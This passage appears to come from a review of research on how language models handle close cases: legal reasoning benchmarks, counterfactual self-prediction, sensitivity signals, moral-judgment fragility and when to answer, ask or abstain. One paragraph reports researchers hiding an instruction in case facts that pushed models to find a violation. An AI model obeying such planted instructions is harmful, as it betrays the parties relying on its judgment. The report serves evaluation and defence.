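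In the paper's worked example, a man sold 2 grams of methamphetamine. The formal version of the drug-trafficking article sets a sentence of up to three years for less than 10 grams without serious circumstances, and at least seven years for 10 to 50 grams. The solver checks the brackets from most to least severe and stops at the first one that fits, which here is the lowest. If the man had sold 12 grams, it would have stopped at the seven-year bracket. His gender could not affect this step because it is not one of the conditions.

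The solver relies on the facts that the language models give it, and in the same example some of those facts were wrong. According to the judgment, the man had earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment, and he was arrested and confessed. The models instead reported previous convictions and a voluntary surrender. From these incorrect facts, the solver validly concluded that he was a repeat offender, which increases the punishment, and that he had surrendered, which can reduce it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can spread through the whole process.

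State of mind seems to be especially difficult. LexGuard scored 81% on identifying the specific offence when an edit changed how the defendant carried out the crime, but only 51% when it changed the defendant's state of mind or role. The 51% figure comes from only about 20 cases.

### Edits with a proved answer

Legal experts can disagree about whether an edit should change the answer. *HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by writing each case in formal logic and using Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, to establish the right answer. The legal cases use simplified rules based on Chinese criminal law, as well as the rules of fictional regulatory systems. The financial cases apply a Chinese university's policy on reimbursing expenses. The problems are about how rules interact, such as when one rule overrides another or an exception changes it.

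The researchers edited each of 250 cases, 138 legal and 112 financial, in two ways, changing a single fact each time. The decisive edit changed the proved answer, and the control edit did not. The models saw the rules and one version of the case at a time, without being told which. The results are in percent.

| Measure | MiniMax-M3, reasoning on | MiniMax-M3, reasoning off | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
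| Original right | 58.4 | 56.4 | 54.8 |
| Decisive edit right | 62.0 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| Decisive edit right, if the original was right | 87.0 | 75.9 | 86.9 |
| Answer changed or missing after the control edit | 23.6 | 34.0 | 22.8 |
| All three versions right | 47.6 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

When these models understood a case, they usually updated their answer correctly. The larger problem was that they got more than 40% of the original cases wrong.

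The control edits upset between a fifth and a third of the answers, mostly in cases that the models couldn't solve reliably in the first place. With reasoning on, MiniMax-M3 got both the original and the decisive edit right in 127 of the 250 cases. It got all three versions right in 119, so the control edit upset 8 of the 127, or 6%. The other 51 failures came from the remaining 123 cases, a rate of 41%. The same calculation from the table gives 11% and 51% for MiniMax-M3 with reasoning off, and 10% and 34% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

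Some of it may also be randomness. Wu and colleagues ran MiniMax-M3 at a setting that makes its output vary, and they did not repeat identical prompts to measure how much the answers change by chance.

Turning reasoning on made MiniMax-M3 more responsive to decisive edits and less likely to change its answer after control edits. None of these models is among the strongest available, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do.

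### Models that convict anyway

*PROSE* examines one kind of error, in which a model still finds a charge proved after an edit has removed its legal basis. The researchers built 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. In each pair, the facts establish the charge in one version but not in the other. Some edits remove an element of the offence. Others add a justification, such as self-defence, or a reason the defendant is not responsible, such as being too young.

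A language model wrote the edited cases, and two criminal-law students independently reviewed every pair that passed the automatic checks. A law professor decided the 12% of pairs they disagreed on. The students saw both versions of each case and the intended reason for the difference, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had labeled the cases without that information.

On 1,147 of these pairs, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, found the charge proved in both versions 54% of the time. Based on how common each type of edit is in the dataset, the error rate was about 37% for edits that removed an element of the offence, 54% for those that made the defendant not responsible, and 91% for those that added a justification, such as self-defence or averting a danger.

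Another test gave the model only a sentence stating that the defendant was accused of the crime. The model still found the charge proved 94% of the time, almost as often as with the full facts, so much of its apparent skill at recognising guilt was a tendency to convict.

Making the model more reluctant to convict in every case would reduce this error but also lose many correct convictions. *PROSE* tries to repair the wrong verdicts selectively, in three steps:

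1. The researchers take pairs that the model judges correctly and compare its internal activity on the two versions. The difference gives a direction that leads from "proved" towards "not proved".
2. For each wrongly judged case, they look for a small shift that reverses the verdict. They base it partly on this direction and weaken the part of the shift that would also disturb correct convictions.
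3. They make one permanent change to the model's weights that reproduces these shifts as closely as possible and leaves correct verdicts alone.

The third step chooses the change Δ*W* that minimises

‖Δ*W K* − *T*‖² / *n* + Σₐ *w*ₐ‖Δ*W K*ₐ‖² / *n*ₐ + *μ*‖Δ*W*‖².

For the wrongly judged cases, *K* holds the internal inputs to the edited part of the model and *T* holds the desired shifts. The first term is small when the change produces those shifts. Each *K*ₐ holds the inputs for one group of correctly judged cases, so the second term penalises any effect on them. The last term keeps the whole change small. The *n*s are the numbers of inputs, and *w*ₐ and *μ* set how much each penalty counts.

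The next table compares this method with two alternatives, again using Qwen3-8B. It shows how often each version of the model found the charge proved, in percent.

| Version of the model | Accusation only | Full facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Uniform shift towards acquittal | 0.2 | 69.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the pairs | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| *PROSE* | 10.3 | 86.1 |

After the selective repair, the model rejected about 14% of charges that the full facts supported, up from about 2%. After the uniform shift, it rejected 31%. On new pairs that the original model had judged "proved" in both versions, the repaired model got both versions right 76% of the time. With GLM-4-9B, a second small model, the figure was 62%.

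Fine-tuning did even better on these pairs, at 96%, but the fine-tuned model found the charge proved every time it saw a bare accusation. It may have learned to recognise traces of the language model's writing in the edited cases rather than what the charge requires. A high score on minimal pairs is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned the legal requirements if the training and test pairs come from the same process. *PROSE* only partly solved the problem on cases from two other collections. When the researchers removed essential evidence from those cases, the repaired Qwen model still found 46% of the unsupported charges proved in one collection and 50% in the other.

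### Does the verdict depend on the law?

A tester can also hold the facts fixed and change the law. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave open models the facts of a case and asked, for example, whether the facts showed a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. They then asked about Article 3, which forbids torture. The models named the legal authority they relied on, as required, in 67–100% of answers. But the verdict changed in only 30–77% of the European human rights and US Supreme Court cases, depending on the model and the test.

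This gap does not by itself show that the models ignored the law, because the right answer may be the same under both articles. A better test uses only cases where the right answers differ. The researchers had 12 such cases, about confidentiality agreements, where they replaced one contractual obligation with another. The models changed their verdicts in 50–67% of them, so they gave at least one wrong answer in a third to a half of the cases. The sample is tiny, but the models were probably not just reacting to wording. In the human rights cases, paraphrasing the question changed 14–23% of verdicts, while substituting a different article changed 31–59%.

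When Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe", models chose a different legal principle in at most 22% of cases. Keeping the same principle may have been correct, because the surrounding text could already contain what the models needed from the precedent.

The researchers also hid an instruction in the facts telling the model to find a violation. Models did so 73–96% of the time, but half of the cases were real violations, where they might have given that verdict anyway. A more informative figure is how often the instruction changed a model's earlier verdict, which was in 19–41% of cases. This is still a serious weakness in a system that reads documents written by the parties to a dispute.

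*Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), a second audit, tested whether models need the rule at all. Five open models judged whether conduct complied with a regulation or platform policy, in 20 areas such as data protection and finance. The researchers deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another area, or turned "must" into "must not". On average, these changes altered each model's verdict in only 1–9% of cases. Four of the five models were right in 90–92% of cases with the rule, and deleting it changed their accuracy by less than 4 percentage points.

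The most likely explanation is that the case descriptions revealed the answers. An account of a company that leaked its customers' records sounds like a violation whether or not the rule is attached. The prompt also cut each rule off after 300 characters, so the important clause may sometimes have been missing even when the rule was included.

Sadhu and colleagues then looked at the cases that a model had judged correctly with the rule and incorrectly without it. Replacing the rule with an unrelated one changed 73–100% of the verdicts in these cases. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that models follow the rule closely when they need it. But they had selected cases in which removing the rule changed the verdict, so it is not surprising that replacing the rule often changed it too.

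Asking the models to quote the relevant clause before answering did not significantly improve any model's accuracy on the cases where the rule had affected verdicts least, and it lowered one model's accuracy by 2.8 points. All five models are old and none is a leading system, so their scores matter less than the lesson for test design. Before using a set of cases to test whether a model applies a rule, a tester should run them without the rule. If accuracy barely falls, the cases can't show whether the model used the rule. Fictional rules, like some of those in *HOLogicBench*, help because a model can't have learned them in training.

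### AI as judge, and the shortage of balancing tests

Some experiments compare models with judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to US federal judges. The materials varied in how sympathetically they presented the defendant and in whether precedent supported or went against the lower court's decision. Precedent should normally affect the answer to the legal question, but sympathy should not. GPT-4o responded only to precedent, while the judges responded only to sympathy. The judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics.

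Posner and Saran returned to the subject in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), testing GPT-5 on a car accident case that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had designed for an experiment with 61 federal judges. The experiment varied which outcome the law favoured, which party was more sympathetic, and whether the law was a fixed rule or a more flexible standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges.

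Because it used a flexible standard, this experiment is closer to a balancing test than the work on statutes is. But the researchers could score the answers only because the standard, too, produced one correct result, so the experiment does not show what a model does when the considerations are nearly equal. Agreement with judges also does not prove that a model is right, since an irrelevant detail influenced the judges in the war crimes experiment.

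Researchers have studied balancing tests much less than statutes. Chen and colleagues leave case law and deliberately open-ended rules to future work, and the cases in *HOLogicBench* and *PROSE* all have definite conditions. Article 8 requires balancing, because it allows a state to interfere with private life when this is necessary for aims such as public safety, but Sadhu and colleagues changed the article rather than the facts to be weighed. They mention one study that did change such facts, Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula's *FACET* (2026), which used American cases about civil wrongs such as negligence. It tested whether the factors that models gave as reasons for their answers changed when the facts did. Moderately well-established factors changed, but the most firmly established ones did not.

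A useful test is possible even without agreed weights. If a model allows the newspaper to print the photograph when the minister's illness slightly affects her work, it should also allow it when the illness affects her work severely and the intrusion is no worse. A tester can strengthen one factor step by step and check that the verdict changes at most once, and in the right direction, without knowing exactly where it should change. This test would miss a model that consistently changes its verdict at the wrong point, so the tester would also need to find out how several lawyers split on each version.

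## Checking whether a model knows a case is close

A helpline would save its staff a lot of work if its AI system could flag which calls are close. For the child who swallowed 2,100 mg, a parent needs to hear that the advice changes at 14 kg under the helpline's rule. An engineer checking the system needs the weight at which the system's own answer changes, which was 13.5 kg for the flawed model described earlier. A model that can state the rule but can't predict its own answers would give both of them the 14 kg figure.

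### Which fact decides the case under the rule

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether changing one piece of evidence could change the decision in a case. Their method, INTERPACT, builds on the scheme described earlier, which marks each condition as satisfied, not satisfied or unknown and combines the marks by a fixed rule.

The researchers took cases about contracts and eligibility rules and had GPT-5.4 rewrite one piece of evidence at a time, for example by reversing or weakening it. A model judged how each edit affected the condition, and they then applied the rule to get the new decision. This produced 6,913 pairs of cases. Because each edit covers only one new state of the condition, they also used the rule to work out the decision for all three states.

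During training, one part of the system estimates *q*(*c*), the probability that the condition is in state *c* after the edit. Another estimates *R*(*c*, *d*), the probability that state *c* leads to decision *d*. The system combines them:

*P*(*d*) = Σ *q*(*c*) *R*(*c*, *d*), and the chance of a change = 1 − *P*(original decision).

Suppose an employed applicant has been approved, and after an edit to the residency papers, the estimates for the residency requirement are 20% satisfied, 70% not satisfied and 10% unknown. Only "satisfied" preserves the approval, so the chance that the decision changes is 80%. If the applicant has no job, all three states lead to a refusal, so the chance of a change is zero.

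In the main test, the trained model saw only the original case, with one piece of evidence marked, and answered yes or no to whether that evidence could change the decision. The evidence could do so in 85 of the 207 test cases, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 58.94% of the time. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of the model's accuracy on those 85 cases and its accuracy on the other 122.

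| Model | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 58.94 | 50.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B without this training | 60.07 | 58.69 |
| Predicted State Execution | 51.05 | 51.63 |
| R²-Guard | 52.98 | 53.33 |
| PairCFR | 59.74 | 60.85 |
| After-State SFT | 62.64 | 57.13 |
| GenRM | 63.77 | 57.19 |
| INTERPACT | 68.28 | 66.61 |

INTERPACT beat all six alternatives, but it beat GenRM by only about nine cases and got almost a third of the test wrong.

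Models did much better when they could compare the original case with an edited version. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B detected whether the decision had changed with a balanced accuracy of 82.59%, and the full INTERPACT system reached 90.83%. The two tasks used different questions, and the full system also received the original decision, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that judging a particular edit is easier than judging whether any edit would matter. Someone who wants to find the decisive fact could therefore write several edits and have a model judge each one. However, on paraphrases and irrelevant additions, the full system wrongly predicted a change 6.30 percentage points more often than GenRM.

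Every rule in the test required either all of its conditions to be met or at least one, and all the trained models had only 4 billion parameters. So the results are weak evidence of how models handle balancing tests, or of how well a leading model would do.

### Where the model's own answer would change

A *self-generated counterfactual* is a model's own statement of what change to the case would have changed its answer. Checking one precisely requires knowing the model's decision boundary, which is where its answer changes. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used tasks small enough to map the whole boundary.

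One task was to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers asked each model about all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. For each prediction, they then asked the model to change the person's details so that it would have predicted the opposite. The changed person, or counterfactual, was *valid* if the model had given the opposite answer for that person. Two further tasks, about house prices and heart disease, used four features each.

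The researchers also measured whether a change was larger than necessary. They took the difference in each feature as a fraction of its range and averaged the fractions:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = (1/*n*) Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / rangeₖ.

The excess is the distance to the model's counterfactual minus the distance to the nearest case that would have worked.

When the seven models were free to make any change, an average of 97.14% of their counterfactuals on the income task were valid, but many of the changes were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 produced valid counterfactuals every time on all three tasks, but overshot by an average of 16%, 42% and 50% of the largest possible distance. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. This is like telling the parent that the advice would be different if the child weighed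 5 kg, which is true but doesn't show the weight at which the advice changes.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the answer, average validity on the income task fell to 36.30%, because most of the changes were now too small to do so. Across all models and tasks, only 14.9% of the counterfactuals were both valid and as small as possible.

Inconsistent answers could explain at most 8.6% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals in the income task. If a model's answers are inconsistent, a counterfactual could be right when the model writes it and wrong when researchers check it. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues gave the model the task in 50 different wordings. Its predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the counterfactuals that had originally failed did so under all 50 wordings.

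In a separate test, o3 picked the nearest of four cases correctly in all 1,000 trials, so difficulty with measuring distance doesn't explain the results either. DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning offers a better clue. In the 30 examples the researchers read, it compared distances correctly but treated the boundary as some other system's, and never addressed what the model's own answer would be. When the researchers told the model to predict its own answer to each candidate, validity on house prices rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation.

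In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) ran a medical version of this test. They gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and asked each model for the smallest realistic change that would make a different, specified answer correct. The model then answered the rewritten question. In one successful case, the question asked what dose of heparin, a blood thinner, to give a 50 kg patient. MedGemma changed the weight to 100 kg, and its answer changed from 1,500 units to the specified 3,000.

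| Model | Original questions right (%) | Valid counterfactuals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1 | 63.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4 | 24.7 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9 | 10.7 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0 | 18.0 |

Of the 900 counterfactuals, 228 were valid. Among the 672 failures, 385 left the model's answer unchanged, 175 altered too much of the case, and 104 just restated the desired answer. For example, GPT-4o mini changed a 24-year-old man with a bowel disease into a woman, which had no effect on the diagnosis.

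When a model's answer stays the same, the test does not show whether the proposed change was inadequate or the model failed to respond to an adequate one. The test also used the first alternative option as the target, even if no small change to the patient could make that option correct. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models, made 837 of the 900 judgments about whether a change was realistic, including many about its own changes. MedGemma made the other 63, and no clinician checked any of the 900. The 25.3% is therefore a rough figure, but the gap between the DeepSeek model's 81.6% and 10.0% is hard to explain by marking errors alone.

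### Whether training improves self-prediction

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a 2026 follow-up by Mayne and other colleagues, is more favourable about models' self-knowledge. It reports that models' explanations of similar decisions help an observer predict their behaviour. An explanation can help in this way even if it doesn't identify exactly where the decision would change.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of tasks. An AI agent searched a model's answers to real users for surprising behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't affect the correct answer, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

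The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. They trained two models, each on roughly 40,000 questions about its own behaviour. They then tested the models on a different task, in which a prompt contained either the user's opinion about who was at fault in a conflict or a hint about the answer to an exam question. The models had to say whether removing the opinion or hint would change their answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the same conversations for comparison. The table shows how often each model said "yes", in percent.

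| Who predicted | Opinion had changed the answer | Opinion had made no difference | Hint had changed the answer | Hint had made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82 | 9 | 83 | 53 |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67 | 12 | 75 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11 | 0 | 45 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32 | 3 | 62 | 3 |

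Before training, the small model almost always answered "yes" and the large one almost always answered "no". Training helped both, but the large model still missed 89% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its answer. On new questions of the kind used in training, both trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8.

This improvement does not seem to come from introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. They note that Li and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction in a narrower test with the same two models, so the question isn't settled. If there is no such advantage, a helpline could use a separate model to predict which edits would matter.

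Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict what the edits would do. But they were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled stronger models.

When a single known fact is in question, changing it and running the model again works better than asking for a prediction. If a model's answer is "go to hospital" at 13 kg and "stay at home" at 15 kg, a tester can try 14 kg, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the switch, and so on. Five questions locate the switch to within 0.1 kg, provided the answer changes only once in that range and the model's answers are consistent. This shows where the model's answer changes, but the tester still needs the rule to know that it should change at 14 kg.

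### Signals that need no self-report

A system can also look for signs of doubt without asking the model to explain itself. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, define a language model's boundary as the set of prompts for which its two most likely outputs are equally likely. They measure how near a prompt *x* is to the boundary by

Φ(*x*) = (log *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *P*(*y*₂ | *x*))²,

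where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two most likely outputs. If a model gives "hospital" a probability of 55% and "home" 45%, Φ is about 0.04. At 95% and 5%, it is about 8.7.

The definition compares complete texts, so "Go to hospital" and "Take her to hospital" count as rivals. Checking whether the *advice* is close requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that give the same advice. If the probabilities are unavailable, they can be estimated by asking the question repeatedly and counting the verdicts, but this takes more than a few runs. A model that chooses "hospital" 80% of the time will give the same verdict in all of three runs about 52% of the time, and in all of ten runs only 11% of the time.

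Confidence that a model states in words is cheaper but can be almost useless, as it was with ChatGPT Health.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, compared several other signals. They wrote physics problems in sets of four that differed only in an irrelevant detail, and a program proved that the detail could not affect the answer. One problem asked for the kinetic energy of a moving object and mentioned the area of the laboratory floor. Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct 36 joules for every floor area, but when the area rose from 10 to 80 square metres, the probability it assigned to that answer fell by almost two-thirds, which a test that only counted changed answers would have missed.

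The researchers called a set sensitive if an irrelevant change could cut the probability of the correct answer by about 40% or more. Half the sets were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B, and 22.9% were sensitive for Llama 3.1 8B. They tested how well different signals predicted which sets were sensitive for Qwen. *AUROC* is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen sensitive set above a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt.

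| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Spread of the model's next-word probabilities | 0.727 |
| Comparing the outputs for two versions of the problem | 0.668 |
| Words in the problem | 0.651 |
| The model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Another language model's opinion | 0.480 |

The difference in performance between the probe and the next-word probabilities could easily be due to chance. Neither would make a good alarm on its own, because when the threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of the stable sets, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive sets and the next-word probabilities missed 64%. When Mishra and colleagues tested the probe on branches of physics left out of its training, they could not distinguish its score from chance. The experiment measures small models' sensitivity to irrelevant details, which is related to closeness but not the same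 thing.

More elaborate tools for reading activations have not done better so far. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three such tools to help it predict how edits would affect Gemma 3 27B. Its AUROC was 0.814 without them and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The tools often picked up both the edited detail and the behaviour, but they almost never showed that one caused the other.

### Whether unstable verdicts mark close cases

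If close cases are the ones in which a model's verdict changes easily, a system could find them by rewording each case. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests this idea on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. Four models judged each post and up to 11 edited versions of it, and 12.4% of verdicts on the edited versions differed from the verdict on the original post.

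| What changed | Different verdicts (%) |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5 |
| An added remark meant to influence the verdict | 10.8 |
| The point of view, such as a retelling in the third person | 24.3 |

For comparison, the models gave at least one different verdict in three identical runs on 8.3% of the posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the trivial edits mostly had no effect beyond this noise. But the 8.3% figure overstates the noise a little, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one edited version has to differ from the usual verdict. If each post's runs vary between only two verdicts, a single unedited run would differ from the usual verdict about 3–6% of the time. GPT-4.1 changed 7.3% of its verdicts after trivial edits, but its three identical runs disagreed on only 3.9% of posts, so the edits themselves affected at least this model.

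How often verdicts changed varied widely with the original verdict. Verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, although an example elsewhere in the paper gives 30.2%. The figure was 50.6% for verdicts that everyone was at fault, 29.8% for the narrator alone, and 8.9% for the other person alone. This fits the idea that instability marks close cases, since blame is probably more evenly balanced when nobody or everybody is at fault. But the pattern could also reflect how common each verdict was, since 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other person. A rare verdict is more likely to be a chance departure from the model's usual verdict, and would then change back whether or not the case was close.

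Disagreement across repeated runs also predicted which verdicts would change. The researchers measured it by normalised entropy,

*NE* = −(1/log 5) Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict *k* out of five possible verdicts. It is 0 if all runs agree and 1 if the five verdicts are equally common. A split of 12 runs to 3 gives 0.31. When they calculated the entropy from 14 runs and compared the edited versions with a separate run, the correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71.

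Some of this correlation is automatic. If a model gives one verdict 80% of the time and another 20%, two runs will differ 32% of the time even with no edit, so the model would seem to react to any edit. The result shows that repeated runs can identify posts on which a model's verdict varies, but it doesn't show that people would find those posts close. A more direct test would compare how much the models' verdicts vary with how evenly the forum's members split.

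Agreement across runs can also give false reassurance. About 38% of the posts kept their verdicts through the trivial edits but got different ones when the point of view changed. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of posts. But in a sample of 100 posts, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, which developers use to set a model's general behaviour, changed 39% of its verdicts. That figure is raised by the sample, which contained more of the fragile verdicts than usual.

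Confident wording didn't indicate a stable verdict either. Shifts in point of view changed the most verdicts, yet after these shifts the models' explanations contained more words such as "clearly" and fewer such as "perhaps".

The written reasoning of models that think at length before answering was more informative. These models sometimes rechecked their conclusion or considered another reading of the post. When they did so under all three ways of presenting the question, their verdicts agreed across the three only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never did. If one model rechecked its conclusion on a post, the others usually did too, which suggests that the post itself was difficult.

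### Why a stable, confident answer can be wrong

Confidence, agreement across runs and flips under rewording all measure how near a case is to the model boundary. They give no direct information about the correct boundary. Take the model that switches its advice at 13.5 kg instead of 14 kg, and suppose that for a child of *w* kilograms its probability of answering "stay at home" is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* − 13.5)/0.1)).

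| Weight | Dose | Correct answer | Chance of "stay at home" | Chance that ten runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.2 kg | 148 mg per kg | Stay at home | 99.9% | 99% |
| 13.8 kg | 152 mg per kg | Go to hospital | 95% | 62% |
| 13.5 kg | 156 mg per kg | Go to hospital | 50% | 0.2% |
| 13.2 kg | 159 mg per kg | Go to hospital | 5% | 62% |

At 13.8 kg the model is wrong 95% of the time, and ten runs will usually agree on the wrong answer. The signs that the case is close are strongest at 13.5 kg, which is further from the true limit. Rewording the parent's message would not expose the error at 13.8 kg, because the dose stays the same. Calculating the dose would expose it, and so would testing the model at 13.8 and 14.2 kg, with the right answers already known.

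Training can improve a model's calibration, but calibrated confidence can still fail to show which cases are close. Suppose a model answers 1,000 calls with 95% confidence each time. It is right on all 950 calls that are far from the line and wrong on all 50 that are close. Exactly 95% of its answers are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same on the close calls as on the rest.

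Asking a second model helps only if its boundary is in a different place.

When there is no rule to calculate from, testers often compare a model's verdicts with people's. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) show in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* that this comparison can also miss a misplaced boundary. They gave 22 models dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages, then changed the context, for example by making the hostages the decision-maker's family. Most changes raised a model's probability of breaking the moral rule by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that firmly followed the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as hesitant ones.

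The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people's verdicts on half of the original versions, but when the dilemma was edited to involve someone close, the shifts in its verdicts had almost no correlation with the shifts in people's (0.09). OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched only 35% of the original verdicts, but its shifts correlated much more strongly with people's when the edit was emotional (0.61). These correlations are rough because there were only 20 dilemmas, but a tester who relies on human judgment in place of a rule should collect it for the edited versions as well as the originals.

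## Deciding whether to answer, ask or hold back

A system that estimates a 5% chance of an emergency still has to decide what to tell the caller. It could give a verdict, ask a question, explain what to do in each case, or decline to advise. The best choice depends on the probability and on how bad each mistake would be.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose first that the system can only answer or abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). This is above zero when

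*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The threshold rises to 80% if a wrong answer loses 4 points, and to about 99% if it loses 100.

The rule goes back to Chow (1970), who worked out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an item. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* states the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering is greater than the fixed loss from abstaining. The two versions agree because, compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + *L*. The expected loss from answering is therefore (1 − *p*)(1 + *L*), which is greater than 1 exactly when *p* is below *L*/(1 + *L*).

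The system can only estimate *p*, and the rule works only as well as that estimate. ChatGPT Health stated almost the same confidence whether it was right or wrong, so abstaining below a set level would probably have removed almost as many right answers as wrong ones.

### A choice between two actions

A parent who calls a helpline will either take the child to hospital or not. If the system declines to advise, the parent still has to choose, but without help. Comparing the two actions directly makes more sense than declining.

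Let *q* be the chance of an emergency, *M* the cost of missing one and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Staying at home has an expected loss of *qM*, and going to hospital has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*F*. Going is better when

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Say a missed emergency costs 50 and a needless visit costs 1. The threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. With a 5% chance of an emergency, the losses are:

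| Advice | Loss if it is an emergency | Loss if it is not | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 50 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Go to hospital | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

The system should send the child to hospital even though it is 95% sure that there is no emergency.

Doubt about the diagnosis is therefore a poor reason to abstain. When the chance of an emergency is 50%, the diagnosis is as uncertain as it can be, but the advice is easy because staying at home has an expected loss of 25 and going to hospital only 0.5. The advice is hardest to choose at 2%, when the system is 98% sure that nothing is wrong. A system that abstained whenever it was unsure of the diagnosis would wrongly hold back at 50% and answer confidently at 2%.

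### What a question is worth

Sending the child to hospital still has an expected loss of 0.95, because the visit is probably unnecessary. A question that settled the matter would remove that loss, so asking is worthwhile when the time, effort and delay involved add up to a loss of less than 0.95.

Most questions are less decisive than that. Suppose 90% of parents whose child has an emergency would answer yes to a question, as would 20% of other parents. After a yes, the chance of an emergency is about 19%, and the child should go to hospital. After a no, it is about 0.7%, and the child can stay at home. The question is worth 0.51, because asking it lowers the expected loss from 0.95 to 0.44. The remaining loss is 0.19 from needless visits and 0.25 from emergencies in which the parent answers no.

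A question is worth asking only if some possible answer would change the advice. A weaker question might get a yes from 60% of the parents with an emergency and 10% of the others. After a no, the chance of an emergency would still be 2.3%, just above the threshold. The child should go to hospital whatever the parent says, so this question is not worth asking, even though the answer would give the system more information.

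The harm from delay also counts against asking. If finding the answer takes an hour, and an hour's delay in a real emergency does harm of 20, the expected harm from the delay is 0.05 × 20 = 1. That is more than even a perfect question could save, so the parent should set off at once.

### Matching the response to the reason for doubt

These sums assume that more information would help, which is true of some close cases and not others.

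When a fact is missing, the system should ask for it. If the caller can't supply it, the system has to decide by comparing expected losses or following a written fallback rule.

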